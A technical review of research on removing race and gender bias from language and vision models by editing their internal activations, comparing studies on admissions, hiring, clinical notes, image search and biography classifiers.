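Here $\bar H$ is the average activation over all races. Race averaging is affine concept editing with 500 directions instead of one, and race projection is ablation. The two baselines are full averaging, which replaces the whole activation with an average over a batch of profiles, and random projection, which removes a random 500-dimensional subspace. The table gives Gemma's results when the subspace came from the same task.

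| Edit | Admissions: BiasScore | Change in acceptance | Hiring: BiasScore | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | – | 8.55 | – |
| Race averaging | 5.75 | +5.00 | 5.31 | +2.31 |
| Race projection | 2.60 | +7.56 | 0.00 | −64.38 |
| Full averaging | 11.94 | −0.81 | 29.30 | −23.81 |
| Random projection | 0.00 | −55.38 | 0.00 | −64.38 |

Race averaging reduced BiasScore by 58% in Admissions and 38% in Hiring without much change in how many applicants Gemma accepted. In Admissions it overcorrected, reversing the order of the groups. White applicants went from the highest acceptance rate (62%) to the lowest (57.5%), and Black applicants went from the lowest (49.75%) to the highest (62.75%). The largest gap between groups shrank from 12.25 points to 5.25.

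The table has three perfect scores of 0.00, and in each case Gemma rejected every applicant after the edit. Equal rejection counts as perfect fairness on this measure.

Even together, the BiasScore and acceptance rate don't show whether an edited model still prefers stronger applicants. For example, a model that accepted every applicant to 11 of the 20 universities and no applicants to the other nine would ignore grades altogether, but it would have a BiasScore of 0 and an acceptance rate of 55%, almost the same as Gemma's original rate.

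In Admissions, most of the bias remained after full averaging, which is odd because averaging the whole activation also averages the race subspace. This may be because later layers read the name again from earlier tokens. If so, an edit at one layer and one token can't remove all the information about race.

### Three changed prompts

For the transfer tests, Nguyen and Tan reused the subspace they had learned from Admissions profiles written as running text, and edited Gemma at layer 11. Each cell below gives the BiasScore, with the change in acceptance in brackets.

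| Edit | Admissions to Hiring | Running text to list | Implied to stated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.28 | 9.50 | 22.32 |
| Race averaging | 2.67 (+4.25) | 3.11 (−37.19) | 4.83 (+20.50) |
| Race projection | 12.22 (−55.56) | 0.00 (−40.94) | 28.91 (−1.62) |
| Random projection | 3.95 (+5.69) | 6.52 (+23.00) | 23.03 (−5.25) |
| Full averaging | 20.67 (−38.06) | 15.19 (−7.75) | 5.05 (+16.19) |

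Nguyen and Tan count the move from Admissions to Hiring as a success. Race averaging cut BiasScore by 63%, but removing a random subspace cut it by 46%, so most of the improvement did not depend on finding the race subspace. Both edits reduced the largest gap between groups in overall acceptance rates from 9.75 points to 1.75.

Random projection is also an erratic baseline. It made Gemma reject every Hiring applicant at layer 12 and accept 71% of them at layer 11. Repeating the test with many random subspaces would show how often a random subspace does as well as the race subspace. The difference between 2.67 and 3.95 comes without a margin of error, so it is weak evidence that the race subspace itself carried over.

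Although the two tasks ask the model for different decisions, they also share most of their wording. Both prompts begin "Given their mix of qualifications", place the name in the opening question, describe the applicant in one sentence and then tell the model to be very selective.

When the profile became a bulleted list, race averaging cut BiasScore from 9.50 to 3.11, a larger relative reduction than the same edit achieved on either of the original prompts. But the average acceptance rate fell from 41% to under 4%. When almost nobody gets in, the groups can't differ by many points. In relative terms, the disparity grew:

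| Running text to list | Asian | Black | Latino | White | Lowest rate as a share of highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 42.00% | 37.25% | 40.25% | 44.25% | 84% |
| Race averaging | 1.25% | 5.25% | 4.75% | 3.75% | 24% |

After the edit, BiasScore improved by two-thirds, even though a Black applicant was about four times as likely to be admitted as an Asian applicant.

The list prompt also changed more than the layout. It gave the university's acceptance rate as 20% instead of 1%, rounded grades to one decimal place and moved the name out of the opening question. Any of these changes could have contributed to the collapse, so the result doesn't show that bullet points alone make the edit fail.

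In the third test, the prompt dropped the name and stated the applicant's race. This reversed Gemma's original preference. The model accepted 18.75% of White applicants, 57% of Black applicants and 70.75% of Latino applicants. Race averaging raised the White rate to 68.75% and cut BiasScore from 22.32 to 4.83. Full averaging, which doesn't use any knowledge of where race is represented, cut BiasScore to 5.05. Nguyen and Tan conclude that activations at this layer were already easy to debias, so the result provides little information about the subspace.

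The subspace did worse on interchange accuracy, which was a harder test. It did no better than a random subspace on lists and on stated race, and it did worse on Hiring than the subspace learned from Hiring. Nguyen and Tan explain that reducing bias only requires disturbing part of the race information, whereas a swap must replace it with the right information.

### The reverse direction and the second model

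Nguyen and Tan also ran the tests in the reverse direction, and the edit learned from lists did carry over to running text. BiasScore fell from 10.94 to 6.44, while acceptance rose by only 2 points. The largest gap between groups shrank from 13.25 points to 3.75. Full averaging lowered BiasScore to 7.31 but left a gap of 8 points, and random projection raised BiasScore. This is better evidence of transfer than the headline result from Admissions to Hiring, although the edit's BiasScore is only slightly better than that of full averaging. Nguyen and Tan find it puzzling that the edit carries over from list to text but not from text to list.

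The other two reverse tests had less clear results. From stated to implied race, BiasScore fell from 12.04 to 4.41, while both baselines raised it, but the acceptance rate also rose by 12 points. From Hiring to Admissions, BiasScore fell from 11.91 to 8.32, mostly because the bias reversed, with White applicants going from the highest acceptance rate to the lowest. The largest gap only narrowed from 10.25 points to 9.

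LLaMA gave weaker results throughout. Its best interchange accuracy was between 72% and 74%. On its original Admissions prompt, race averaging reduced BiasScore from 14.20 to 9.58, but White applicants replaced Asian applicants as the favoured group. In Hiring, the edit increased BiasScore from 26.79 to 37.84. The acceptance rate for Asian applicants fell from 83% to 20%, while the rate for White applicants rose from 50% to 84.5%.

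Applying LLaMA's Admissions subspace to Hiring lowered BiasScore from 27.70 to 0.00, but only because the model accepted every applicant. The switch from list profiles to running text could not be tested because LLaMA accepted nearly everyone whose profile was in running text. For the switch from implied to stated race, the published acceptance rates exactly match those of the ordinary Admissions test. This suggests a copying error, so that result deserves little weight.

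### Separate representations or a fitted template

Nguyen and Tan conclude that race representations are specific to the decision setting and that debiasing will probably have to be tailored to each one. If "setting" means the task, their results fit this conclusion poorly, because the forward edit did better on a new task with the same template than on the same task with a new template.

Another explanation is that the model represents race similarly across prompts, but the search found a subspace that fits only one template. A 500-dimensional subspace of a 2,048-dimensional space has $500\times1{,}548=774{,}000$ degrees of freedom, and the search had 2,000 training pairs. The subspace could include directions that affect the answer only in combination with that template's wording. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes the general problem that a subspace may pass the interchange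 test because the search was flexible enough to find a fit, even if the model doesn't use that subspace as its mechanism.

The evidence for such a fit is incomplete. The subspace reached 85% on separate test pairs, so its score was not simply due to memorised training pairs, though the test pairs used the same template. Training was also short, with one pass through the data in batches of 32, or about 63 updates. Even a subspace with thousands of dimensions can score poorly. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), the subspaces learned for the carried digit in addition filled about half of the activation. Swapping them produced the exact expected answer on only 1.6% of held-out problems in one version of the model and 12.5% in another, though that test is harder than a choice between "Yes" and "No".

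The neutral value could also explain part of the failure, but not all of it. If the average $\bar H$ came from running text, race averaging would move list activations to a point that may be unusual for lists, and the model might answer "No" to everyone. But an interchange swap between two lists uses no average, and the subspace still did no better than a random one.

If race lay in unrelated subspaces in the two formats, edits should not transfer in either direction, but the edit learned from lists worked on running text. A partial overlap fits the results better. The list subspace may contain enough of what matters in running text, while the text subspace may miss something important in lists or include something harmful there. Training a much smaller subspace on both formats at once would help test this. Small subspaces can carry over in other cases. According to the companion page to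 *One Mechanism for Many Mental Spaces*, an eight-dimensional subspace that selects between, say, a cup's colour in reality and in a painting scored 0.71 to 0.89 on a different type of context, compared with 1.00 on its own type.

Later work supports the idea that the form of a racial cue matters. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models*, trained probes on clinical notes in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Black patients, the directions learned from explicit mentions of race corresponded to words such as "African" and "black", while those learned from indirect cues such as language or country of origin corresponded to "Haiti" and "Caribbean". The indirect cues were not first names, so this result is only loosely comparable to Nguyen and Tan's third test. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found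 that models trained to follow human values overlook race in early layers when the context is ambiguous, unlike the same models without that training. Neither study repeats Nguyen and Tan's transfer tests, and Karvonen and Marks report the contrary result that race directions from synthetic prompts reduce bias on real résumés.

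## Race and gender directions from synthetic prompts applied to real résumés

Karvonen and Marks chose their test partly because Nguyen and Tan's edit had carried over poorly between prompt templates. They took race and gender directions from short artificial scenarios and applied them, without refitting, to real résumés from the information technology sector. Their edit removed most of the racial gap in four models, but it also made one of them accept many more applicants of both races.

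### Computing the edit

The scenarios come from Alex Tamkin and colleagues' 2023 study of discrimination. A language model wrote 116 templates, each roughly a paragraph long, about decisions such as whether to hire someone or grant credit. Changing the names and pronouns in a template produces matching prompts for different groups. Karvonen and Marks then computed the edit in four steps, separately for each layer of the model.

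1. They averaged the activations over all tokens of the prompts for each group, which gives $r_+$ and $r_-$ (for race, White and Black).
2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each entry by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of that entry, and scaled the result to length 1:

$$\tilde d=\frac{r_+-r_-}{\sigma+10^{-4}},\qquad u=\frac{\tilde d}{\|\tilde d\|}$$

3. They set the neutral value halfway between the two groups' projections:

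$$b=\tfrac12\big(\langle r_+,u\rangle+\langle r_-,u\rangle\big)$$

4. While the model read a résumé, they moved every token's activation to the neutral values for race and gender, at every layer:

$$v'=v-\sum_{d\in\{\text{race},\,\text{gender}\}}\big(\langle v,u_d\rangle-b_d\big)\,u_d$$

The sum applies both corrections to the same starting activation, so each projection equals its midpoint only if the two directions are perpendicular.

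Dividing by the standard deviation stops a few entries with very large values from dominating the direction. Suppose the groups' averages differ by $(4,1)$ and the standard deviations are 8 and 1. The unscaled direction points mostly along the first entry. The scaled direction is $(0.5,1)$, or about $(0.45,0.89)$ at length 1, and points mostly along the second. Editing with the scaled direction changes the first entry less but leaves more of the group difference in place. The averages still differ by $(2.8,-1.4)$ after the edit, about three-quarters of the original distance, whereas the unscaled direction would have removed the whole difference.

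Karvonen and Marks found that scaling reduced the loss of general ability in Google's Gemma-3 models, whose activations are exceptionally large. Ablation, which sets the projections to zero, damaged these models far more and left them unable to give valid answers. It had worked in early trials on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B.

### When anti-bias instructions stop working

The résumés come from a study of hiring bias by Akshaj Veldanda and colleagues. Karvonen and Marks took the 120 résumés in the IT category and dropped nine longer than 12,000 characters. They ran each of the remaining 111 four times, presenting the candidate as a Black man, a White man, a Black woman and a White woman, so the acceptance rate for each race or gender is based on about 222 answers.

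In the simple setting, the prompt contained an instruction to screen candidates, a résumé, one of four anti-bias instructions, and a request for a "Yes" or "No". The anti-bias instructions ranged from a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal to three paragraphs on equal treatment. The realistic setting added a company's name and the culture description from its careers page. Some tests also included an instruction to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%.

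The instructions seemed to work in the simple setting, where the average racial gap was at most 2 percentage points in the four open models. When the prompt included a description of Meta, Mistral's gap rose to 11.6 points, and Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. In the three commercial models, they persisted when Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity from the description.

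The size of the gap also depended on the instruction. Mistral favoured Black applicants by 4.1 points when the prompt warned of legal consequences and by 14.9 points when it asked the model to check for hidden assumptions. Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. On 63 résumés, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the applicant's identity changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

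The contrast between the settings may be partly due to how many applicants the models accepted. In the simple setting the four open models accepted 86–95% of applicants, which limits how large a gap can be. Adding Meta's description lowered Mistral's rate from 87% to 40%, so many more decisions were close. Gemma-2 27B and Gemma-3 27B still accepted about 80%, and their racial gaps were only 2.1 and 3.8 points. The simple setting may therefore have hidden a bias that the instructions never removed.

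### Effects on the racial gap

The table gives each racial gap in points, averaged over the four instructions, before and after the edit. Positive numbers mean a gap in favour of Black applicants. In the last column, the applicant's college was the only signal of race.

| Model | Simple setting, no edit | Meta | General Motors, top 10% | Meta, college only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 → −0.6 | 5.7 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −1.0 |
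| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 → 0.2 | 5.3 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 2.6 → 1.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 → −0.5 | 5.3 → 0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 |

For the college test, Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added one line about an alumni group from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Editing the models along directions learned from names in unrelated scenarios removed most of the gap between the two groups of colleges. This suggests that the models inferred race from the college and were not responding only to differences in prestige. In Gemma-3 12B the edit overcorrected, and the model showed a small preference for the mostly White colleges under all four instructions.

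Karvonen and Marks report that the edit always brought bias below 2.5%. This is true of the averages over four instructions, where gaps in opposite directions cancel. If we ignore direction, Mistral's average racial gap with Meta's description still fell substantially, from 11.6 points to 1.9, but not to 0.6.

The gender result for Gemma-3 12B is much weaker. The model's average gap fell from 2.6 points in favour of women to 0.7. But the gap grew from 3.6 points to 5.4 with one instruction, and went from 0.5 in favour of women to 3.2 in favour of men with another. The average size of the gap, regardless of direction, fell only from 2.6 points to 2.3. A gap of 5.4 points is a difference of 12 answers out of 222, so some of these changes may be noise.

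### Effects on acceptance and general ability

Equal acceptance rates can come from raising one group's rate, lowering the other's, or changing both. The next table gives acceptance rates with Meta's description, averaged over the four instructions, and the change in accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | White applicants | Black applicants | MMLU, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
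| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% → 33.2% | 45.5% → 32.7% | −0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% → 79.5% | 80.7% → 79.1% | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% → 86.5% | 85.1% → 86.9% | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% → 66.9% | 58.6% → 67.1% | −3.71 |

Mistral became fairer almost entirely by accepting fewer Black applicants. In Gemma-3 12B, the edit raised both groups' acceptance rates well above the higher of the two original rates, 48.3% and 58.6%, and average acceptance rose by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the Gemma-3 12B result, because the edit could have equalized the groups at any rate between the original two. With the General Motors description, the top-10% rule and the longest instruction, the edit raised this model's acceptance rate from 56% to 80%.

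The neutral value $b$ may be responsible. It comes from paragraph-long scenarios, and the edit applies it to every token of a résumé, including tokens unrelated to race or gender, so it may shift all of them. The loss on MMLU, which involves no applicants, fits this explanation. Computing $b$ from résumés while keeping the direction fixed would test it. In the simple setting, the edit changed no model's average acceptance rate by more than 1.8 points, so a test on simple prompts would have missed the problem.

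### Limits of the résumé test

The study used real résumés but simulated the hiring decision. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they tested only two races and two genders, gave the models no detailed job descriptions and did not reproduce a full hiring process. Even under the top-10% rule, the open models accepted 59–77% of applicants on average before the edit. An employer that interviews one applicant in ten would need a much higher threshold, and the edit might behave differently for applicants near it.

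*HALF* (2025), a benchmark for fairness in realistic uses, is a suitable dataset for adding job descriptions. It contains 500 pairs of long job descriptions and anonymised résumés from a recruitment platform for technology workers. Its prompts state gender and ethnicity in a phrase at the start of the résumé, so it would also test another kind of demographic signal.

Résumés can reveal an applicant's group through details other than names and colleges. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés set in Singapore and found that languages helped the models infer ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. A language model wrote those résumés, so they vary less than human ones. *PopResume* (2026) also argues that inserting demographic details by hand breaks their natural relationship with the rest of the résumé. If race is correlated with employment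 history among actual applicants, for example, changing the name on a fixed résumé can't show how editing the model affects decisions based on that history.

In a follow-up, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) steered hiring decisions on the same 111 résumés using an expertise direction. They computed it by subtracting average activations on sentences by novices from those on sentences by experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years." In Gemma-2 2B, steering toward expertise raised the hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering away lowered it to 24.8%. In Gemma-2 9B, only steering away from expertise had an effect, lowering the rate from 78.4% to 52.7%.

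This is further evidence that a direction from short artificial sentences can control decisions about full résumés. But projections onto the direction did not reliably track those decisions. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise projections than accepted ones. Fuentes and Mueller found no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups in any of these models, although the projections did differ by group. They did not test a debiasing edit.

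### Comparison with the admissions study

The two studies of race edits reached different conclusions, but they also differed in most of their design.

| | Nguyen and Tan | Karvonen and Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the edit | 500 dimensions in Gemma, 1,000 in LLaMA | One direction per attribute at each layer |
| How they found it | Training on decisions that should change with the name | Difference between group averages |
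| Where they applied it | Final token, one layer | Every token, every layer |
| Selection prompts | One template per task | 116 scenario templates |
| Models | 2B and 3B parameters | 12B to 27B parameters |
| Test prompts | Changed artificial profiles | Real résumés with company descriptions |

No experiment has isolated which difference matters. The number of templates is a plausible cause, because averaging over 116 scenarios tends to cancel signals specific to one wording. The position of the edit is another, because after an edit at one layer and token, later layers may pick up race or gender from the name again. Editing at every token and layer prevents this, at least along the chosen direction.

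The evidence about model size is less clear. *Fairness Pruning* reports that, in models of up to 3 billion parameters, zeroing neurons that respond to demographic attributes pushed bias in both directions. But the score used to choose the neurons did not measure whether each one pushed toward or against a stereotype, which could explain the result regardless of model size.

The two studies' outcomes also differ less than their conclusions suggest. On bulleted lists, Nguyen and Tan's edit narrowed the gap, but the acceptance rate collapsed. With Gemma-3 12B, Karvonen and Marks's edit removed a gap but substantially raised the acceptance rate. This change was smaller, and the model still distinguished between résumés, but measuring only the gap would have missed both problems.

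A factorial experiment could separate the causes. It would use the smallest and largest Gemma-2 models (2B and 27B) and vary three other factors, each with two settings:

- a single difference-of-means direction, or a learned subspace that fills a quarter of the activation;
- an edit at the final token of one layer, or at every token and layer;
- selection prompts from one scenario template, or the same number of prompts spread over 116 templates.

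This gives 16 combinations. Each edit should be tested on held-out prompts like those that produced it and then, without refitting, on the same set of résumés. The effect of a factor is the average result over the eight combinations with one setting minus the average over the eight with the other. Every combination should be tested because the factors may compensate for each other. For instance, editing a single direction may work only when the edit covers many layers, while editing a large subspace may work at just one layer.

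The first factor still mixes the size of the edit with the method of finding it. Adding a condition that uses a one-dimensional subspace learned by distributed alignment search would separate the two. The experiment also needs a prompt on which both models are biased before editing, which may take some searching because Fuentes and Mueller's smaller models showed no hiring gaps. Researchers should choose that prompt using different résumés from those in the final test, report acceptance rates alongside the gap, and repeat each edit with many random directions.

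A much easier first step would be to repeat Karvonen and Marks's edit with directions from a single template. If this edit still closed the gap on résumés, the variety of scenarios could not be what made the original edit work.

### Patient stories and clinical notes

In medicine, an edit that worked on simple prompts had little effect on realistic ones. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for SAE features in Gemma-2 2B and 9B that predicted whether a hospital discharge summary belonged to a Black or a white patient, although only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The best feature in each model fired on phrases such as "African American" and on mentions of cocaine, incarceration and gunshot wounds.

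Other researchers' labels for the SAE features, based on general text, were often wrong for these notes. A feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" fired on heart-valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore relabelled the features using clinical text before choosing those related to race.

Amplifying the race feature made the models judge more patients to be at risk of becoming belligerent. The share rose by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 in the 9B model. Amplifying the corresponding feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively.

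Ahsan and Wallace then tried to reduce bias by setting the feature to zero. In the simple task, the model wrote a short story about a patient with a given condition, and they counted how often the patient was Black. They compared zeroing the feature with adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

| Condition in the story | No change | Anti-bias instruction | Feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
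| Cocaine abuse (2B) | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension (2B) | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids (9B) | 99% | 84% | 73% |

In the realistic tasks, the models read clinical notes or medical scenarios and answered "Yes" or "No" about a patient's risk or need for pain medication. Each case came in two versions that differed only in the stated race. Ahsan and Wallace zeroed seven race-related features in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model. This had no effect on the racial difference in three of five tests. In the other two, it reduced the difference by 0.05 logits out of 0.51 and by 0.03 out of 0.18. Editing five layers at once did no better. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced bias in four of the five tests and overcorrected in the fifth.

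Their explanation is that race may be more dispersed and entangled with medical concepts in complex notes. But the tasks also differ in what the model does with race. In the stories, the model writes the patient's race, so zeroing a feature for Black identity can directly make those words less likely. In the clinical tasks, race is already in the input, and the model can use it through other features or layers. A fairer test of realism would keep the yes-or-no question and vary only the length and detail of the case.

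The clinical result is compatible with the success on résumés because the two studies made different edits. Karvonen and Marks moved a difference-of-means direction to a neutral value at every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace zeroed a few SAE features at one or five layers. Applying the résumé edit to the paired clinical notes would show whether the field or the type of edit explains the difference in results.

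### Faces, occupations and image search

In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a vision-language model that represents an image as a vector, here with 512 entries. They ranked the entries by how well they predicted gender in FairFace, a set of labelled faces, and in FACET, a set of images of people in 52 occupations. The top 100 entries for the two datasets had 40 in common, compared with about 20 expected by chance. An earlier method that replaces the best FairFace entries with neutral values therefore edits many of the wrong entries on FACET.

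Zhao and colleagues replaced this method with affine concept editing along several directions instead of one. They trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removed the direction it used, and repeated the process on what remained. They then set the removed directions to a neutral value, the average over images that were hard for a classifier to label.

On FairFace, removing one direction was far from enough to erase race, which a new classifier could still identify from seven categories with 71% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 27% after five directions were removed and 19% after ten, compared with 14% for guessing. But removing ten race directions also cut accuracy on gender from 95% to 68% and on age from 60% to 47%. The race figures measure whether a classifier can recover race, whereas the résumé study measured decisions, so they don't show that removing one direction was insufficient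 in the résumé study.

Removing directions lost nearly all its advantage over replacing entries on FACET. On FairFace, replacing 100 entries had left the accuracy of predicting gender almost unchanged at 94%, while removing five directions had lowered it to 68%. On FACET, Zhao and colleagues measured how much the model's rate of assigning each occupation differed between two demographic groups. Removing five directions reduced this difference by 14–16% in three models, and replacing entries reduced it by 13–15%, a gap well within the margins of error. How well a method hid an attribute on the selection data was a poor guide to how much fairer it made the model on other images.

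Results were better for image search on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, where the five-direction edit reduced the over-representation of one gender by 21–59%, depending on the model. The margins of error were wide, however. On FACET, leaving out the neutral value hardly changed the difference between groups and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 points. Ablation therefore did little harm in these models, but in Gemma-3 it prevented valid answers.

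## Gender features removed from a classifier of biographies

In the studies of race edits, researchers found what to edit by using prompts labeled by group. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for cases where labels can't separate the unwanted concept from the wanted one. In SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a person inspects the SAE features that a classifier depends on and removes those that seem irrelevant to its task. On a classifier that had confused profession with gender, SHIFT followed by retraining raised accuracy from 62% to 93%, as high as that of a classifier trained on unbiased data. Critics later reached about the same accuracy by deleting words such as "she" from the text, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well SHIFT would work on text that only implies a person's gender.

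### The biased classifier

For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 short biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, with a median length of 72 tokens. They searched for lines that open with a name and an occupation, then removed this first sentence so that a classifier must infer the occupation from the rest. They could label each person as male or female from the pronouns, because such biographies are usually written in the third person.

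Marks and colleagues used only the biographies of nurses and professors. Their ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts profession perfectly. Their balanced set has equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. They trained a linear probe on the ambiguous set to predict profession from the activations of Pythia-70M, averaged over all tokens of a biography. The probe mostly learned to detect gender, since its answers on the balanced set matched the person's gender in 87.4% of cases (counting "nurse" as a prediction of "female") and their profession in 61.9%.

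The ambiguous set can't reveal this mistake, because a rule based on gender and a rule based on profession both fit it perfectly. Most remedies need some examples that separate the two rules, such as biographies of male nurses. SHIFT doesn't need such examples, but it requires a person who can recognise gender features and knows that gender is irrelevant to the task.

### How SHIFT ranks, judges and ablates features

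Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations at each layer and on the outputs of the components inside each layer. They then estimated how much the probe depends on each SAE feature. Let $m(x)$ be the probe's loss on biography $x$, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, and let $a$ be the feature's activation value. The feature's indirect effect is the change in loss from setting that value to zero:

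$$\text{IE}=m(x\mid a=0)-m(x)$$

Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the model for every feature, so they estimated it from gradients. The simplest estimate multiplies the gradient at the current value by the planned change, $-a$. They used a more accurate one, which averages the gradient at ten points between zero and the current value:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}=-a\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{ka/10}$$

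Suppose the loss is 1.0 when a feature is at 0, falls steadily to 0.4 as the feature rises to 1, and stays at 0.4 for higher values. If the feature is at 2, setting it to zero raises the loss by 0.6. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so the simple estimate is that the feature has no effect. Of the ten points, five lie on the slope, where the gradient is −0.6, and five on the flat part, where it is zero. The average gradient is −0.3, and multiplying it by the change in the feature, −2, gives the correct 0.6.

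Marks and colleagues summed each feature's effects over the tokens of a biography, averaged the sums over biographies, and kept the 67 features whose effects passed a threshold. For each feature, they read the passages that activated it most in the Pile, a large collection of general text, and looked at which tokens' probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and set all 55 to zero on every biography. As an optional last step, they retrained the probe on the ambiguous set with these features still at zero.

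### Results on the balanced set

All figures in the table are percentages on the balanced set. The gender column gives the share of answers that match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
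| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Ablating 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Ablating 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Probe trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Marks and colleagues judged the features by reading them on general text, and those judgements carried over when they edited the features on biographies. The features that people picked gave the same average accuracy as those with the largest effect on gender predictions in the balanced set, and a better result for the worst group. The judgements might not have carried over, since Ahsan and Wallace had found that labels based on general text were often wrong for clinical notes.

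Retraining the probe is a demanding test of the ablation because gender predicts profession perfectly in the training data. If gender were still easy to read from the edited activations, the bias should return. It did not, and average accuracy rose to the level of a probe trained on balanced data, although the worst group remained about 3 points behind.

A later version of the paper repeated the experiment in Gemma-2 2B, where retraining mattered more. Ablating 43 features raised accuracy only from 67.7% to 76.0%, and accuracy for the worst group was then 50.0%. Retraining raised these figures to 95.0% and 92.9%. Ablating the same number of random features changed almost nothing in either model.

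The choice of SAE also affects the result. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general SAEs with specialised ones meant to capture rarer concepts, which raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5% before retraining. After retraining, the advantage shrank to half a percentage point.

### Deleting the words instead

Ten of the 55 features came from the SAE at the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined any token with the others. A feature there can respond to "she" or "Mrs" but not to anything that depends on the rest of the sentence. In a 2025 forum post, critics of the experiment ablated only these ten features and then tried removing gendered words from the text.

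| Change | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating all 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Ablating the 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Ablating the other 45 features | 84% | 58.5% |
| Deleting gendered words, new probe on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

In the last method, which uses no SAE, the critics deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a new probe on the ambiguous set, where gender and profession still coincided. This probe did as well as SHIFT with retraining. They also reached 92.7% using a different model's embeddings, averaged over each biography. Averaging ignores word order, so distinguishing these nurses from these professors hardly requires a language model.

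Two details favour SHIFT. First, the deletion result depends on the layer. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, a probe trained after deletion reached only 86.5%, compared with 93.1% for SHIFT with retraining, although anyone building a classifier can use layer 1 instead. Second, deletion requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem, whereas reading the features could reveal an unwanted signal that nobody had suspected.

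The 45 later features are harder to interpret. Ablating them alone recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the edit does not depend entirely on the embedding layer. They could represent gender as a concept or respond to the same pronouns after more processing. We can't tell which from these biographies, because De-Arteaga and colleagues used gendered words to label people's gender, and nearly every biography should contain one.

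The critics blame the dataset for this. They write that Bias in Bios, like any other simple dataset, is poorly suited to evaluating SHIFT, and that their results do not show SHIFT to be a bad method.

### Gender without pronouns

A biography can reveal gender without a pronoun or a title, for example by saying that someone "captained the women's rowing team" or lives "with a husband and two sons". A feature that responds only to "she" and "her" would be inactive on both phrases, so setting it to zero would have no effect on them.

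De-Arteaga and colleagues measured how much gender information remains in biographies after first names, pronouns and titles are deleted. They trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text, using a sample balanced by occupation and gender. A classifier that used only which words occur was right 65.5% of the time, and a recurrent neural network was right 68.2% of the time. The words the network relied on most included "women", "husband" and "mother". A network trained to predict occupation from the reduced text gave "women" more weight than a network trained on the full text did. They concluded that deleting every word correlated with gender would not be feasible.

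The critics' probe succeeded despite these remaining clues, probably because nurses and professors describe such different work that a classifier gains little from using gender. Other occupations are harder to tell apart. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a classifier may use gender to separate physicians from surgeons, who do similar work but differ in gender balance. Given the full text, their simplest classifier correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female ones.

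Researchers could run a better test on the same dataset by training a probe on male surgeons and female physicians after deleting names, pronouns and titles, and then ablating the gender features that SHIFT selected on nurses and professors. If accuracy on female surgeons and male physicians improved, the features would have to capture more than the deleted words. Researchers should also ablate the embedding features separately, because one that fires on "husband" could produce part of the improvement.

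### The natural mix of biographies

Neither set in the SHIFT experiment resembles the biographies as De-Arteaga and colleagues collected them. According to *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), the share of women ranges from 9.7% among rappers to 92.8% among dietitians, with many occupations in between. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports that a model given only the occupation predicts gender with 62% accuracy.

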